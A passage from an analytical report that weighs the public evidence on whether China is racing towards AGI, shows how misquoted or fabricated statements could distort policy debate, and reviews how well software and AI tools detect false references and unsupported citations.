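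Short deadlines have a similar effect, because an analyst with an hour to write a briefing may have no time to check a quotation against the transcript or find out whether three reports share a source. Even an analyst who knows that a quotation is weak may have only one line in which to report it, which can leave no room for the doubt. The WMD Commission noted that articles in the President's Daily Brief were too short to leave much room for qualifications, and that their headlines left none.

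Leaders may also form their opinions without waiting for the intelligence services. In both of her Cold War cases, Yarhi-Milo found no sign that American decision-makers based their conclusions about Soviet intentions on the formal national estimates. A statement quoted in a newspaper could therefore influence a president even if the intelligence agencies give public statements no weight.

Most participants in public debate, including journalists, campaigners and many legislators, have no access to secret reporting and have to judge Norvia by published statements and think-tank reports. Some will repeat a threatening quotation without caring whether it is true, as one analyst suspected of Russian officials who repeated false American quotations. A legislature could vote for a larger military budget partly because of the quotation, whatever the intelligence services think. Norvia's analysts,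 even those who ignore speeches, would then take the increase in spending as evidence of hostile intentions.

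## The evidence for what China and the United States intend with AI

Outsiders can't see whether China's leaders want to be first to AGI, so American analysts rely heavily on what Chinese officials have said and written. The statement they cite most is a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published in 2017. According to *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), that goal comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI.

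In its 2017 AI development plan, the State Council wrote that China should become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The sentence that sets this goal doesn't mention AGI. The plan is a genuine document, but analysts interpret it differently. Some treat it as the start of a Chinese effort to build AGI, while others see an ordinary industrial policy.

### The commission's call for a Manhattan Project

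The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advises Congress on the security implications of economic ties with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating from the Pentagon for the supplies they need. All 12 members approved the report.

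One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the 793-page report. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely reports finding only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend an American race. Reuters printed Helberg's remark unchallenged in a 300-word story, which Lovely expected to have far more readers than the report.

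Lovely claims only that the commission gave no evidence that China is racing, not that China isn't. The criticism appeared on the day the report came out, and counting mentions of "AGI" could miss evidence that uses another term. But Lovely also found very little analysis of China's AI intentions in any terms. The commission received classified briefings and can put what it learns from them in a classified annex, so the public report may not contain everything it knew.

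Two commissioners later gave a justification that doesn't depend on secret evidence. In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the others. Kuiken said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is the closest thing to a public reply to Lovely that has surfaced, though Axios didn't ask what evidence the commission had that China was racing.

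Kuiken's argument is precautionary. If coming second would be disastrous, it could make sense to start early without knowing what China wants. But then Helberg's claim adds nothing to the argument, and no Chinese statement could count against it. The argument also ignores how China would respond. In a comment that Lovely reprints, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that an American victory would show other countries that AGI is possible and give them a reason to start racing.

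The commission's later work focuses more on other kinds of competition. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the next annual report called for a large initiative on quantum technology and AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), by a commission analyst, describes a Chinese strategy of spreading AI through the economy and improving it through use, instead of betting on a single breakthrough model. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published in November, has one chapter on China's use of data and another on its attempt to control the "AI stack", the chain of technologies from chips to finished models.

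### The case that China is pursuing AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang offer more evidence than Helberg did. Both work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group that studies Chinese-language sources. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) describes a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modelling human thought, and attributes to China's leaders the aim of a "first-mover advantage" in AI. That phrase concerns AI in general, so it doesn't by itself show that they want to be first to AGI.

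CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reads the 2017 plan as announcing that China intended to create broadly capable AI, "also called" AGI. The study checks this against Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. The study concludes that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine.

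Checking a statement against research is better than relying on the statement alone, but the papers can't show how urgently the government wants AGI or whether it would put AGI ahead of other goals. Research that might lead to AGI can also have more ordinary uses, and the sample ends in the year ChatGPT came out. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* calls general AI a "state-sponsored goal", but describes a range of research, including alternatives to the large language models that American companies favour.

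Lovely reads the 2017 plan differently. The plan set a 2030 target of one trillion yuan for the Chinese AI industry, or about $190 billion in today's money by Lovely's estimate. A commercial forecast puts the 2030 AI market at $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. Lovely concludes that the State Council had normal industrial growth in mind, not a technology that would transform the world economy. This is a reasonable reading of the target, but a figure from 2017 is weak evidence of what the leadership has wanted since ChatGPT was released.

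### The case that China isn't racing

In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They rely mainly on policy documents:

- The 2024 Resolution on Reform and Modernization, which Xi Jinping and other Politburo members drafted, sets out economic and technological goals and proposes an "AI security oversight system".
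- The AI+ Initiative promotes the use of AI across the economy.
- The AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced in 2025, calls for international cooperation to keep AI safe and controllable.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and that there is no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. They don't say that China has no interest in AGI.

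Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes a similar case. It reports that the AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led project would need. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also says Chinese developers are racing along other lines of progress. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher whom Transformer quotes, says these are efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

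Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, made an earlier version of the sceptical argument, though he was discussing China's abilities more than its aims. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), he said that writers pointed to China's large number of AI patents without mentioning that researchers abroad cited American patents more often than Chinese ones. His estimate of China's strength is out of date because Chinese models have improved enormously since 2019, but his warning that misinformation about China could lead to bad American policy is still relevant.

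Public documents are weak evidence that a government has no secret AGI project, because it wouldn't describe one in an economic plan. Spending is harder to hide. Luong cites estimates that four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. These figures are uncertain, since another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion. US export controls also limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy, so low spending could reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of ambition. Luong leaves open whether China chose its approach or adopted it out of necessity.

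Gwern's comment summarises a podcast in which the physicist Steve Hsu described his meetings with investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's, but after the meetings he said there was no Chinese Manhattan Project. His account deserves some weight because it goes against his usual view, but readers of Lovely's article get it third-hand and can't tell which officials he met.

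There are fewer independent sources than there seem to be. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so someone who reads both it and The Wire China hears from some of the same researchers twice. On the other side, several of the CSET publications list Hannas and Chang among their authors.

The two cases are also more compatible than the word "racing" implies. Chinese scientists could be working towards AGI with state support, as Hannas and Chang argue, while the government gives priority to factories and economic growth. The American proposal depends on the stronger claim that China's leaders see AGI as a contest and are mobilising to win it. The CSET research supports the claim about scientists much better than the claim about leaders.

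### What *tongyong rengong zhineng* means

Part of the dispute is about the Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The first makes English-speaking readers think of a machine that matches or surpasses people at nearly everything. The second could describe a system that works for a factory, a hospital and a tax office.

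Hannas and Chang consider the supposed difference a myth. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they explain that Ben Goertzel, who spent years working in China, popularised the term "AGI" in the early 2000s, and that his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept. They say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They conclude that both countries are "talking the same endgame".

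Luong distinguishes Chinese "general AI" from AGI. In *Two Loops*, general AI means systems with broad abilities that serve development goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. A footnote, citing page 3 of *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), adds that the Chinese term does not equate such systems with human intelligence.

The commission's analyst cites Hannas and Chang for a distinction that they dismiss in the interview. CSET's summary of the 2022 report helps explain how this could happen. The researchers rejected "AGI" as ambiguous and set aside its usual association with human-level intelligence because they wanted to cover several routes to broadly capable AI. Their own choice of vocabulary doesn't establish what a Chinese official means by the term, so the footnote's soundness depends on what else the cited page says.

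Both views may be partly right. Scientists who put "AGI" in brackets have made their meaning clear, but an official drafting an economic plan may be using the term more loosely. According to Transformer, China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, contains a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". If a translator wrote "AGI" there, analysts would see an apparent commitment to AGI in one of the state's main planning documents. If the translator wrote "general-purpose AI" instead, the sentence would attract little notice. The verb "explore" is cautious in either version, but a writer in a hurry might leave it out.

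### Company founders and government ministers

Even with an accurate translation, an analyst still needs to know whom the speaker represents. Transformer reports that the chief executives of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI. Those remarks are good evidence of the companies' hopes, but founders also talk about grand ambitions to attract staff and investors. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

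Officials tend to describe AI differently. China's top economic planning body, writing in the state newspaper People's Daily, compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. But a single official text can contain evidence for both sides. According to a summary by Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, the science minister, Yin Hejun, wrote an essay that called AI a new focus of competition between the great powers but also advocated international cooperation and equal emphasis on development and governance. An analyst who accurately quoted only one of these points could still mislead readers about the essay.

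American analysts also disagree about whether Chinese companies' actions reveal the government's intentions. Many of these companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called this "a deliberate PRC [People's Republic of China] strategy to expand global dependence." Luong also describes strong state support for open models but treats the motive as unsettled. Companies with few advanced chips have commercial reasons to give models away, since outside developers will then improve them.

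Leaders of American companies have made claims about China's aims too. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. Transformer, which repeats the story, adds that one official later concluded the claim was a sales pitch. An analyst who sees the same phrase years later should ask whether it came from new evidence about China or from an American company seeking money.

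### An official summary and a public speech

Xi's own words carry more authority than a founder's or a minister's, but outsiders often get only a summary. On 25 April 2025, he chaired a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. CSET translated the account published by Xinhua, China's state news agency, as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). It reports what Xi "stressed" and "pointed out", without quotation marks around his words. Anyone who quotes a sentence from it as Xi's own words is quoting an English translation of Xinhua's paraphrase.

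In its introduction, CSET says that Xi emphasised the importance of achieving superiority in AI. The fuller passage, as reported by Xinhua, is conditional, with Xi saying that China would need breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools if it was to "win superiority in the field of AI". CSET links to the Chinese text, so readers of Chinese can judge whether "gain an advantage", which sounds less like a plan to dominate other countries, would also have been a fair translation.

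Both sides can cite the rest of the summary. Xi wanted to mobilise national capabilities and master advanced chips, which fits the idea of a race. But he also called for a strong focus on applications, warned of unprecedented risks and described AI as a possible "international public good". The summary doesn't mention AGI, but Xi may have mentioned it at the session, because Xinhua did not publish the full speech.

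In July 2026 Xi spoke publicly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Specialists' comments in DigiChina's *Forum* show that even a public speech requires a lot of interpretation. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that the Chinese word for "controllability" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The 2025 summary seems to use it in at least two of these ways. One passage calls for "autonomously controllable" software and hardware in the context of self-reliance, and another calls for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable.

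Arcesati found a more specific phrase in the 2026 speech, "loss of control", which she thinks probably refers to AI systems misbehaving. It was Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. But she doesn't think the speech shows that Chinese leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad. An essay in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech had suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgement and power.

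Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi had given the risks of AI a prominent place in his remarks, whereas Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end. She called this a "subtle but meaningful" shift, but wasn't sure whether it was strategic or opportunistic. Specialists have long studied Chinese speeches for such shifts, which can reveal real changes. But a mistranslated or invented phrase could also look like a change of policy to someone reading this closely.

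### Pillsbury's *The Hundred-Year Marathon*

American analysts debated the evidence for China's hidden aims well before language models appeared. In his 2015 book *The Hundred-Year Marathon*, Michael Pillsbury, who had advised the US government on China for decades, argued that China was secretly working to replace the United States as the leading power. His main evidence was the writing of Chinese military researchers, who studied the Warring States, an ancient period of Chinese conflict, for ways to topple a stronger rival. Pillsbury believed that these "hawks" sometimes understood the leaders' thinking better than the moderates Americans usually met.

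In *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception*, Mattis (2015) checks parts of Pillsbury's book against other records. Pillsbury claimed that China had manoeuvred Richard Nixon into restoring relations through signals that began in 1969. Mattis points out that Nixon had publicly called for a new relationship with China in a 1967 article. In a memo of 1 February 1969, soon after taking office, Nixon told officials to encourage the idea that his administration was exploring a rapprochement. Pillsbury counted two Chinese nuclear tests near the Soviet border among the signals of welcome. Mattis notes that they took place at Lop Nur, China's only test site.

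Pillsbury also described, under a false name, a Chinese "defector" who had misled American intelligence about China's willingness to reform. Mattis used the payments and the arrest date in the book to identify her as an FBI informant who had been a permanent US resident since 1972 and had never been a Chinese official. He doubted that analysts at the CIA and other agencies would have based their judgements on her reports. Mattis's complaint was that Pillsbury had described real people and events misleadingly, not that he had invented a source.

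These errors weaken the book's argument, but they don't show that China's aims are benign. Mattis thought that China probably exploited American eagerness for better relations, and he called Pillsbury's broader concerns sensible. McKinney (2016) was more dismissive in *Michael Pillsbury's China Nightmare*, mocking Pillsbury for presenting China's wish to be strong, prosperous and respected as a secret plan. The hardest question is how far the military writers speak for the leadership, since even a genuine quotation from a colonel may show only what that colonel thinks.

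Mattis predicted that the book would have little effect on policymakers. Pillsbury's website, The Hundred-Year Marathon, reproduces press reports that suggest otherwise. In one, the New York Times describes the White House summoning him to the Oval Office before Donald Trump's 2018 meeting with Xi in Argentina. Politico called him a key figure behind Trump's confrontational China policy. Authors tend to put flattering coverage on their websites, and Pillsbury's access to Trump doesn't prove that the book changed Trump's mind. Still, Pillsbury evidently had access to policymakers even though his account of China's intentions was disputed.

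### How Chinese readers see American aims

Chinese analysts face the same problems with American sources. The commission only advises Congress, but a reader in Beijing could take its Manhattan Project proposal as proof that the US government had decided to race for AGI. Trump administration officials also disagreed about AGI. According to Transformer, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

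Helberg's remark could now cause a further mistake. He was a member of an advisory commission when he said in 2024 that China was racing, but he later became an under secretary of state. A Chinese writer who quotes the remark accurately but gives his later title would make it look like a statement of government policy.

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is better evidence because it is official policy. It opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. That sounds at least as threatening as Xi's "superiority", though officials may have meant commercial dominance. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. This may reassure Chinese analysts no more than Xi's talk of a public good reassures Americans.

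The plan may have affected the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai when it came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One country's words may plausibly have strengthened the advocates of a race in another, but a secondhand comment from one unnamed person can't show that Chinese policy changed.

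Public evidence of how Chinese officials read American AI policy is scarce, and press coverage is a poor substitute. In August 2026 Guancha, a Chinese news site, reported on a commission paper about China's use of data, calling the commission hawkish and accusing it of hype. Guancha worked from a Reuters story, so its readers got an American document through two news organisations and a translation. The article also quotes Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, who said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. That seems likely, but Simon is an outside specialist and not a Chinese official.

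### Where a false quotation could do harm

None of these disputes depended on a source that an AI invented. The danger that such sources pose to this debate is an inference from how people argue in it and from fabrications found elsewhere.

MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted the commission as defining AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", but the posted summary of the report has "surpass". MeriTalk may have misquoted the report, or the commission may have corrected its text after publication. The difference matters little here, but a similar change in a translated sentence about Chinese aims could make a hope of doing better than a rival look like a plan to displace it.

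The sceptics' case seems especially vulnerable to a false quotation because it depends partly on an absence of evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, so one convincing fake quotation of Xi doing so would seem to refute them. If a writer attributed it to a closed Politburo session, readers couldn't use the official summary to disprove it. An invented quotation of Xi rejecting AGI would damage the opposing case in the same way.

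If a paper included a sensational fabricated quotation from Xi, specialists who read Chinese would probably notice it and ask why nobody had seen it before. A duller fabrication, attributed to a provincial official or an institute director, might go undetected, particularly if it matched what readers already believed about China. It would change few minds by itself, but writers on both sides build their arguments from many minor remarks, and only some of their readers can check the Chinese.

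## Finding false references and quotations

To check a footnote, a reader has to confirm that the source exists and that it says what the author claims. Software can help with both. It finds most false references to journal articles, although it also flags many real ones as false, and it is less reliable at judging whether a source supports a claim. Both checks are harder for the speeches and ministry documents cited in a report on Norvia.

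### Does the source exist?

The first step is to extract the authors, title, publication, date and link from the footnote. This is enough to expose an author called "Firstname Lastname" or a date in the future. It also causes false alarms, because software that reads PDFs can garble a title and then search for the garbled version. Most of İlter's "phantom" citations probably arose this way.

The checker then follows the identifier, usually a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that should lead to the publisher's page. Naddaf and Quill describe a fabricated article on mental health whose DOI begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere. But a broken identifier doesn't prove that a work is invented. In an experiment they describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were fabricated, and 45% of those to real works contained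 errors, often a wrong or invalid DOI. Because a working identifier may lead to an unrelated paper, the checker also has to compare the page with the footnote.

Searching several indexes for a reference's title catches fabricated references that have no identifier. Xu and colleagues counted two titles as a match if they were more than 90% similar, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. They found no match for 0.4% of references in real papers, compared with 50.3% of model-generated references.

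A missing entry may only mean that the source is obscure, since no database covers everything. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) created *HALLMARK*, a set of test references for comparing citation checkers. They found that AI agents with access to several databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. They recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it, and otherwise asking a person to check.

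An index can also list a work that doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips only in Google Scholar's citation records, and its volume and page numbers didn't fit the journal. The best check in such cases is the publication's own table of contents. Xu and colleagues checked the complete proceedings of a 2021 conference for "Heimdallr", a paper supposedly from that conference, and didn't find it.

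Checking a reference's authors and year as well as its title catches real titles listed under the wrong names, which a title search alone would miss. Such details can also help identify a real work when the title is wrong. Xu and colleagues' software flagged one reference with a badly distorted title, but the reviewers used the authors and conference to find the actual paper. The comparison can't show whether a person or a model made a mistake, since both get co-authors wrong.

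If a web page has disappeared, the checker can look for a copy in the Wayback Machine. A copy shows that the page existed and what it contained on a particular day, which is useful if a ministry has since edited a speech. The lack of a copy is only weak evidence of fabrication, because the archive is missing many real pages.

### Does it say that?

Once the checker has the source, they can search its text for the quoted words. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) matches sentences in three stages that would also suit quotations. It looks first for an identical sentence, then for a pair in which one sentence contains the other, and finally for a sentence that shares enough words. A quotation that matches only at the last stage would suggest that the author had put a paraphrase in quotation marks.

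A text search would not find Dreve's English sentence in a Norvian transcript, so the checker needs the Norvian wording. Finding the words is also not enough to confirm the quotation, because the interviewer may have said them, or Dreve may have been describing a view he rejects.

The last step, judging whether the passage supports the claim, is the hardest to automate. Suppose one sentence in a report says that Norvia fears falling behind, that Dreve expects the first country with AGI to write the rules, and that a crash programme is therefore likely, with a single footnote to Dreve's speech. Only the second claim relies on the speech. A tool that compares the whole sentence with the transcript may flag an accurate citation as false, or miss a false claim because another one matches.

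He et al. have an AI model rewrite the claim before checking it. The model keeps only what the footnote should support, makes the source the subject of the sentence, and joins the remaining statements with "and" so that none is overlooked. It then selects up to ten relevant sentences from the source, and a classifier labels the citation accurate, a minor error or a major error. Rewriting the claim improved the results of all 18 classifiers they tried, mainly because the selected sentences were more relevant.

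Even a correct verdict at this step shows only whether the claim matches its source. If a newspaper invented Dreve's remark, a report that quotes the newspaper accurately will still pass.

### Tools that test existence

Evaluating a checking tool requires both the share of false references it catches and its false-positive rate, which is the share of sound references it wrongly flags. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents, having checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. Kim and colleagues used 1,119 references. Most of the false ones were made by altering real entries or by asking a model to invent them.

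| Checker | Test | False references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| DOI lookup alone | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | Kim and colleagues | 48% | 5% |
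| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no search | Kim and colleagues | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| Lookup program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kim and colleagues | 99% | 4% |

The two tests aren't directly comparable, because Badalova and Mayr counted wrong details as well as inventions, and three documents are a small sample. In the last row, a lookup program settles the easy cases and passes only the uncertain ones to an AI model. Kim and colleagues developed that program alongside the test, so they treat its score as the best it could achieve.

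False-positive rates are also unstable. Rewording the instructions changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of sound references in May 2026 and 15% in September. GPT-5.1's rate without search rose from 41% to 76% on papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which were too recent to be in its training text. A later audit found that 27 papers labelled as false in the reference answers were real, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them.

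Xu and colleagues got much worse results when they asked 13 models with web search to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references. Average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% that guessing would give. Baidu's ERNIE did best at 56%, but only because it labelled nearly everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references. The models were older than the best ones in Kim and colleagues' test, which may explain part of the difference.

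### Tools that test support

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested models on citations that people had already graded. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did best. It found 55 of 220 errors when given the whole cited article, and 113 when software first picked out the five most relevant sentences.

Accuracy was 69% both times, so if the second method found 58 more errors, it must also have wrongly flagged about 58 more sound citations. Sarol and colleagues then used it on 2,898 citations of well-known papers, and it flagged 34% as wrong. That figure can't be used as an estimate of the real error rate, because the tool misses about half of all errors and also flags many sound citations.

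He and colleagues tested newer models on 144 citations from library and information science. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines how many errors a tool finds with how often its labels are right, averaged over the three labels. A perfect score is 1. The best score was 0.69 when the process was fully automatic and 0.75 when people had rewritten the claims and chosen the evidence, so finding the right passage is only part of the difficulty.

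Results in law are similar. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI checker's verdicts with 131 that two people had agreed on. The checker found 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were right. But when choosing among four verdicts, it matched the people only 45.8% of the time, so it was better at finding problems than at explaining them. Claims that something is absent also caused trouble, because there may be no passage to cite for them. The case that China isn't racing to AGI relies partly on such claims.

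BibAgent has much higher published scores. *BIBAGENT* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it narrows a long article to a few passages and sends only the difficult cases to a large model. With the full text available, it scored between 80.2% and 100%, depending on the underlying model, compared with 54.8% to 96.8% when the same models instead read the whole article.

BibAgent may find fewer misquotations in a real report than those scores suggest. An AI model wrote the 6,350 test citations, and all of them were wrong, so the test can't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its test on 100 known fabrications. BibAgent also got three attempts at each citation and succeeded if any attempt gave the right verdict and a correct explanation. A tool with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt would score 87.5%.

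BibAgent's most unusual feature is a method for sources behind a paywall. It collects what later papers say about the source, groups similar statements, and calculates

V = Σ vⱼγⱼ.

Here vⱼ is +1 if a group of statements supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. The weight γⱼ depends on how influential the papers in the group are, and the weights add up to 1. BibAgent accepts the citation if V is above 0.3 and rejects it if V is below −0.3. It gives no verdict if V is between these values or if fewer than six later papers are available. On the 3,810 simpler test citations it scored 54.2–80.3%, whereas the same models with web search scored 2.1–36.2%.

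The method works only if later writers read the source. Li and colleagues concede that it could reproduce a collective misconception. It would probably have confirmed the "core interest" remark if applied to press coverage of the South China Sea in 2010, because so many articles repeated the same report.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a tool catches 95% of false references and wrongly flags only 0.5% of sound ones. This is better than any tool in the table above, taking both scores together. If p is the share of references that are false, the share of flags that are right is

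0.95p / (0.95p + 0.005(1 − p)).

The table applies this to three collections from earlier sections. The middle row is for a hypothetical set of 10,000 references, with hallucinated citations at the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for SSRN.

| Collection | False references | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lancet* audit | 4,046 of 97.1 million | 3,844 | 485,480 | 0.8% |
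| SSRN | 191 of 10,000 | 181 | 49 | 79% |
| ENISA report | 26 of 492 | 25 | 2 | 91% |

The same tool is nearly useless in the first collection and very useful in the last. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to review 2,530 flagged references. At that pace, the same team would need 16 years to review the 489,000 flags in the first row. The *Lancet* team's filters avoided this workload. If the 91% precision that CIDRAP reports applies to the final count, the system wrongly flagged about four valid references per million.

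The first row also depends on the audit's count of false references, which is close to a lower bound. If 0.27% of the references were false, as Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, about a third of the flagged references would actually be false.

Nobody has shown that all 26 of ENISA's incorrect footnotes were fabricated. The 91% is therefore the chance that a flagged footnote needs correcting, even if the only error is a broken link to a real page. Real tools would also do worse. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates from the earlier table, which were measured on references to computing papers, about 24 of 99 flags on ENISA's report would be correct.

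A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. A flag from the imaginary tool has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.005 = 190. If a second, equally accurate and independent tool also flagged a reference in the *Lancet* collection, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the reference was false would rise from 0.8% to 60%. But two tools that search the same index will both miss the same obscure journal, so their agreement adds much less. Treating their flags as independent is the same mistake as counting three reports of Dreve's remark as three sources.

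References that a tool accepts may also be invalid. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references their software had accepted and found none invalid. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or about 16,000 missed references among the 2.2 million they examined.

### Why policy sources are harder

The large audits mostly left out the kinds of sources that analysts of foreign governments use. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 490 turned out to be websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. In a report on Norvia, such sources could make up most of the footnotes.

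Zhao and colleagues say fabrications are probably easiest to detect in science, because it has indexes and editors. They point out that nothing comparable exists for a factual claim in a policy memo. A think-tank report may have no DOI, and its publisher can revise it without changing the web address. A government page may disappear after an election or a reorganisation, before any archive has copied it.

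Chinese and Russian texts are harder to check. An English footnote may give a translated title that appears nowhere in the original, and two translators may spell the author's name differently, so an English search can miss a real document. *Nature*'s journalists couldn't reach a conclusion on 13 of their 100 suspicious papers, some of which cited regional journals in other languages. An English search can also make a mistranslation look correct, because it may find several articles that all copied it.

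Remarks from closed meetings and anonymous officials may have no record to search. A checker can confirm that the *New York Times* printed the "core interest" claim, but not that any Chinese official made the remark.

A tool that can answer only "real" or "fake" will mislabel quotations when the evidence is unresolved. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) criticises existing detectors for having no category for such evidence. That category may be the most important one for policy research, because it lets an analyst treat a quotation as unverifiable instead of accepting or dismissing it.

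### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors such as Pangram estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Badalova and Mayr consider them unsuitable for finding false citations because they don't check whether a reference exists or whether its details are right. Someone can write a paragraph by hand but paste in a footnote from a chatbot, or use AI to improve the English in a report whose sources are all sound.

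AI-assisted writing is now too common for an AI-text detector to narrow the search much. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of it. If a detector flagged 89% of papers, including every one with a fabricated reference, only about one in 250 flagged papers would contain a fabricated reference at the *Lancet* audit's rate for early 2026.

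The detectors are of some use, since Zhao and colleagues found more hallucinated references in papers with more AI-assisted writing. An editor with time to check only a few manuscripts might reasonably start with the flagged ones. But a flag is not evidence against any particular footnote, and a report that passes may still contain invented sources.

Software can find clues in the reference itself. Naser trained a classifier on only the text of references, with no database lookup. Given one fabricated and one real reference, it rated the fabricated one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, even when the fabrication came from a language model whose output was not in the training data. The classifier is therefore useful for deciding what to look up first. But it was trained on scholarly references, so a reference to Dreve's speech would register as unusual whether or not he gave the speech.

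### AI checkers and human readers

AI checking costs just over one US cent per citation, according to He et al., so checking a report with 200 footnotes would cost about $2.40. Most of that pays for a model to read the full source, which someone must first obtain. If Xu et al.'s 16 human reviewers worked full time, they spent about an hour on each flagged reference, although each reference had at least two checks.

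Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. In the data that Sarol and colleagues used, the graders agreed only weakly on which citations were accurate (a kappa of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement), so some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been defensible. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators reached 0.75 after several rounds of practice and revised guidelines.

AI judges can be too lenient. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that an AI judge and human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the AI accepted a claim that the researchers had not. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) used an AI judge to compare 70 clinical claims with short verbatim quotations. The judge agreed with two people about as well as they agreed with each other, but it was stricter whenever it disagreed with either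 of them. Its task was probably easier, since it was given the exact quotation and didn't have to find the evidence in a long document.

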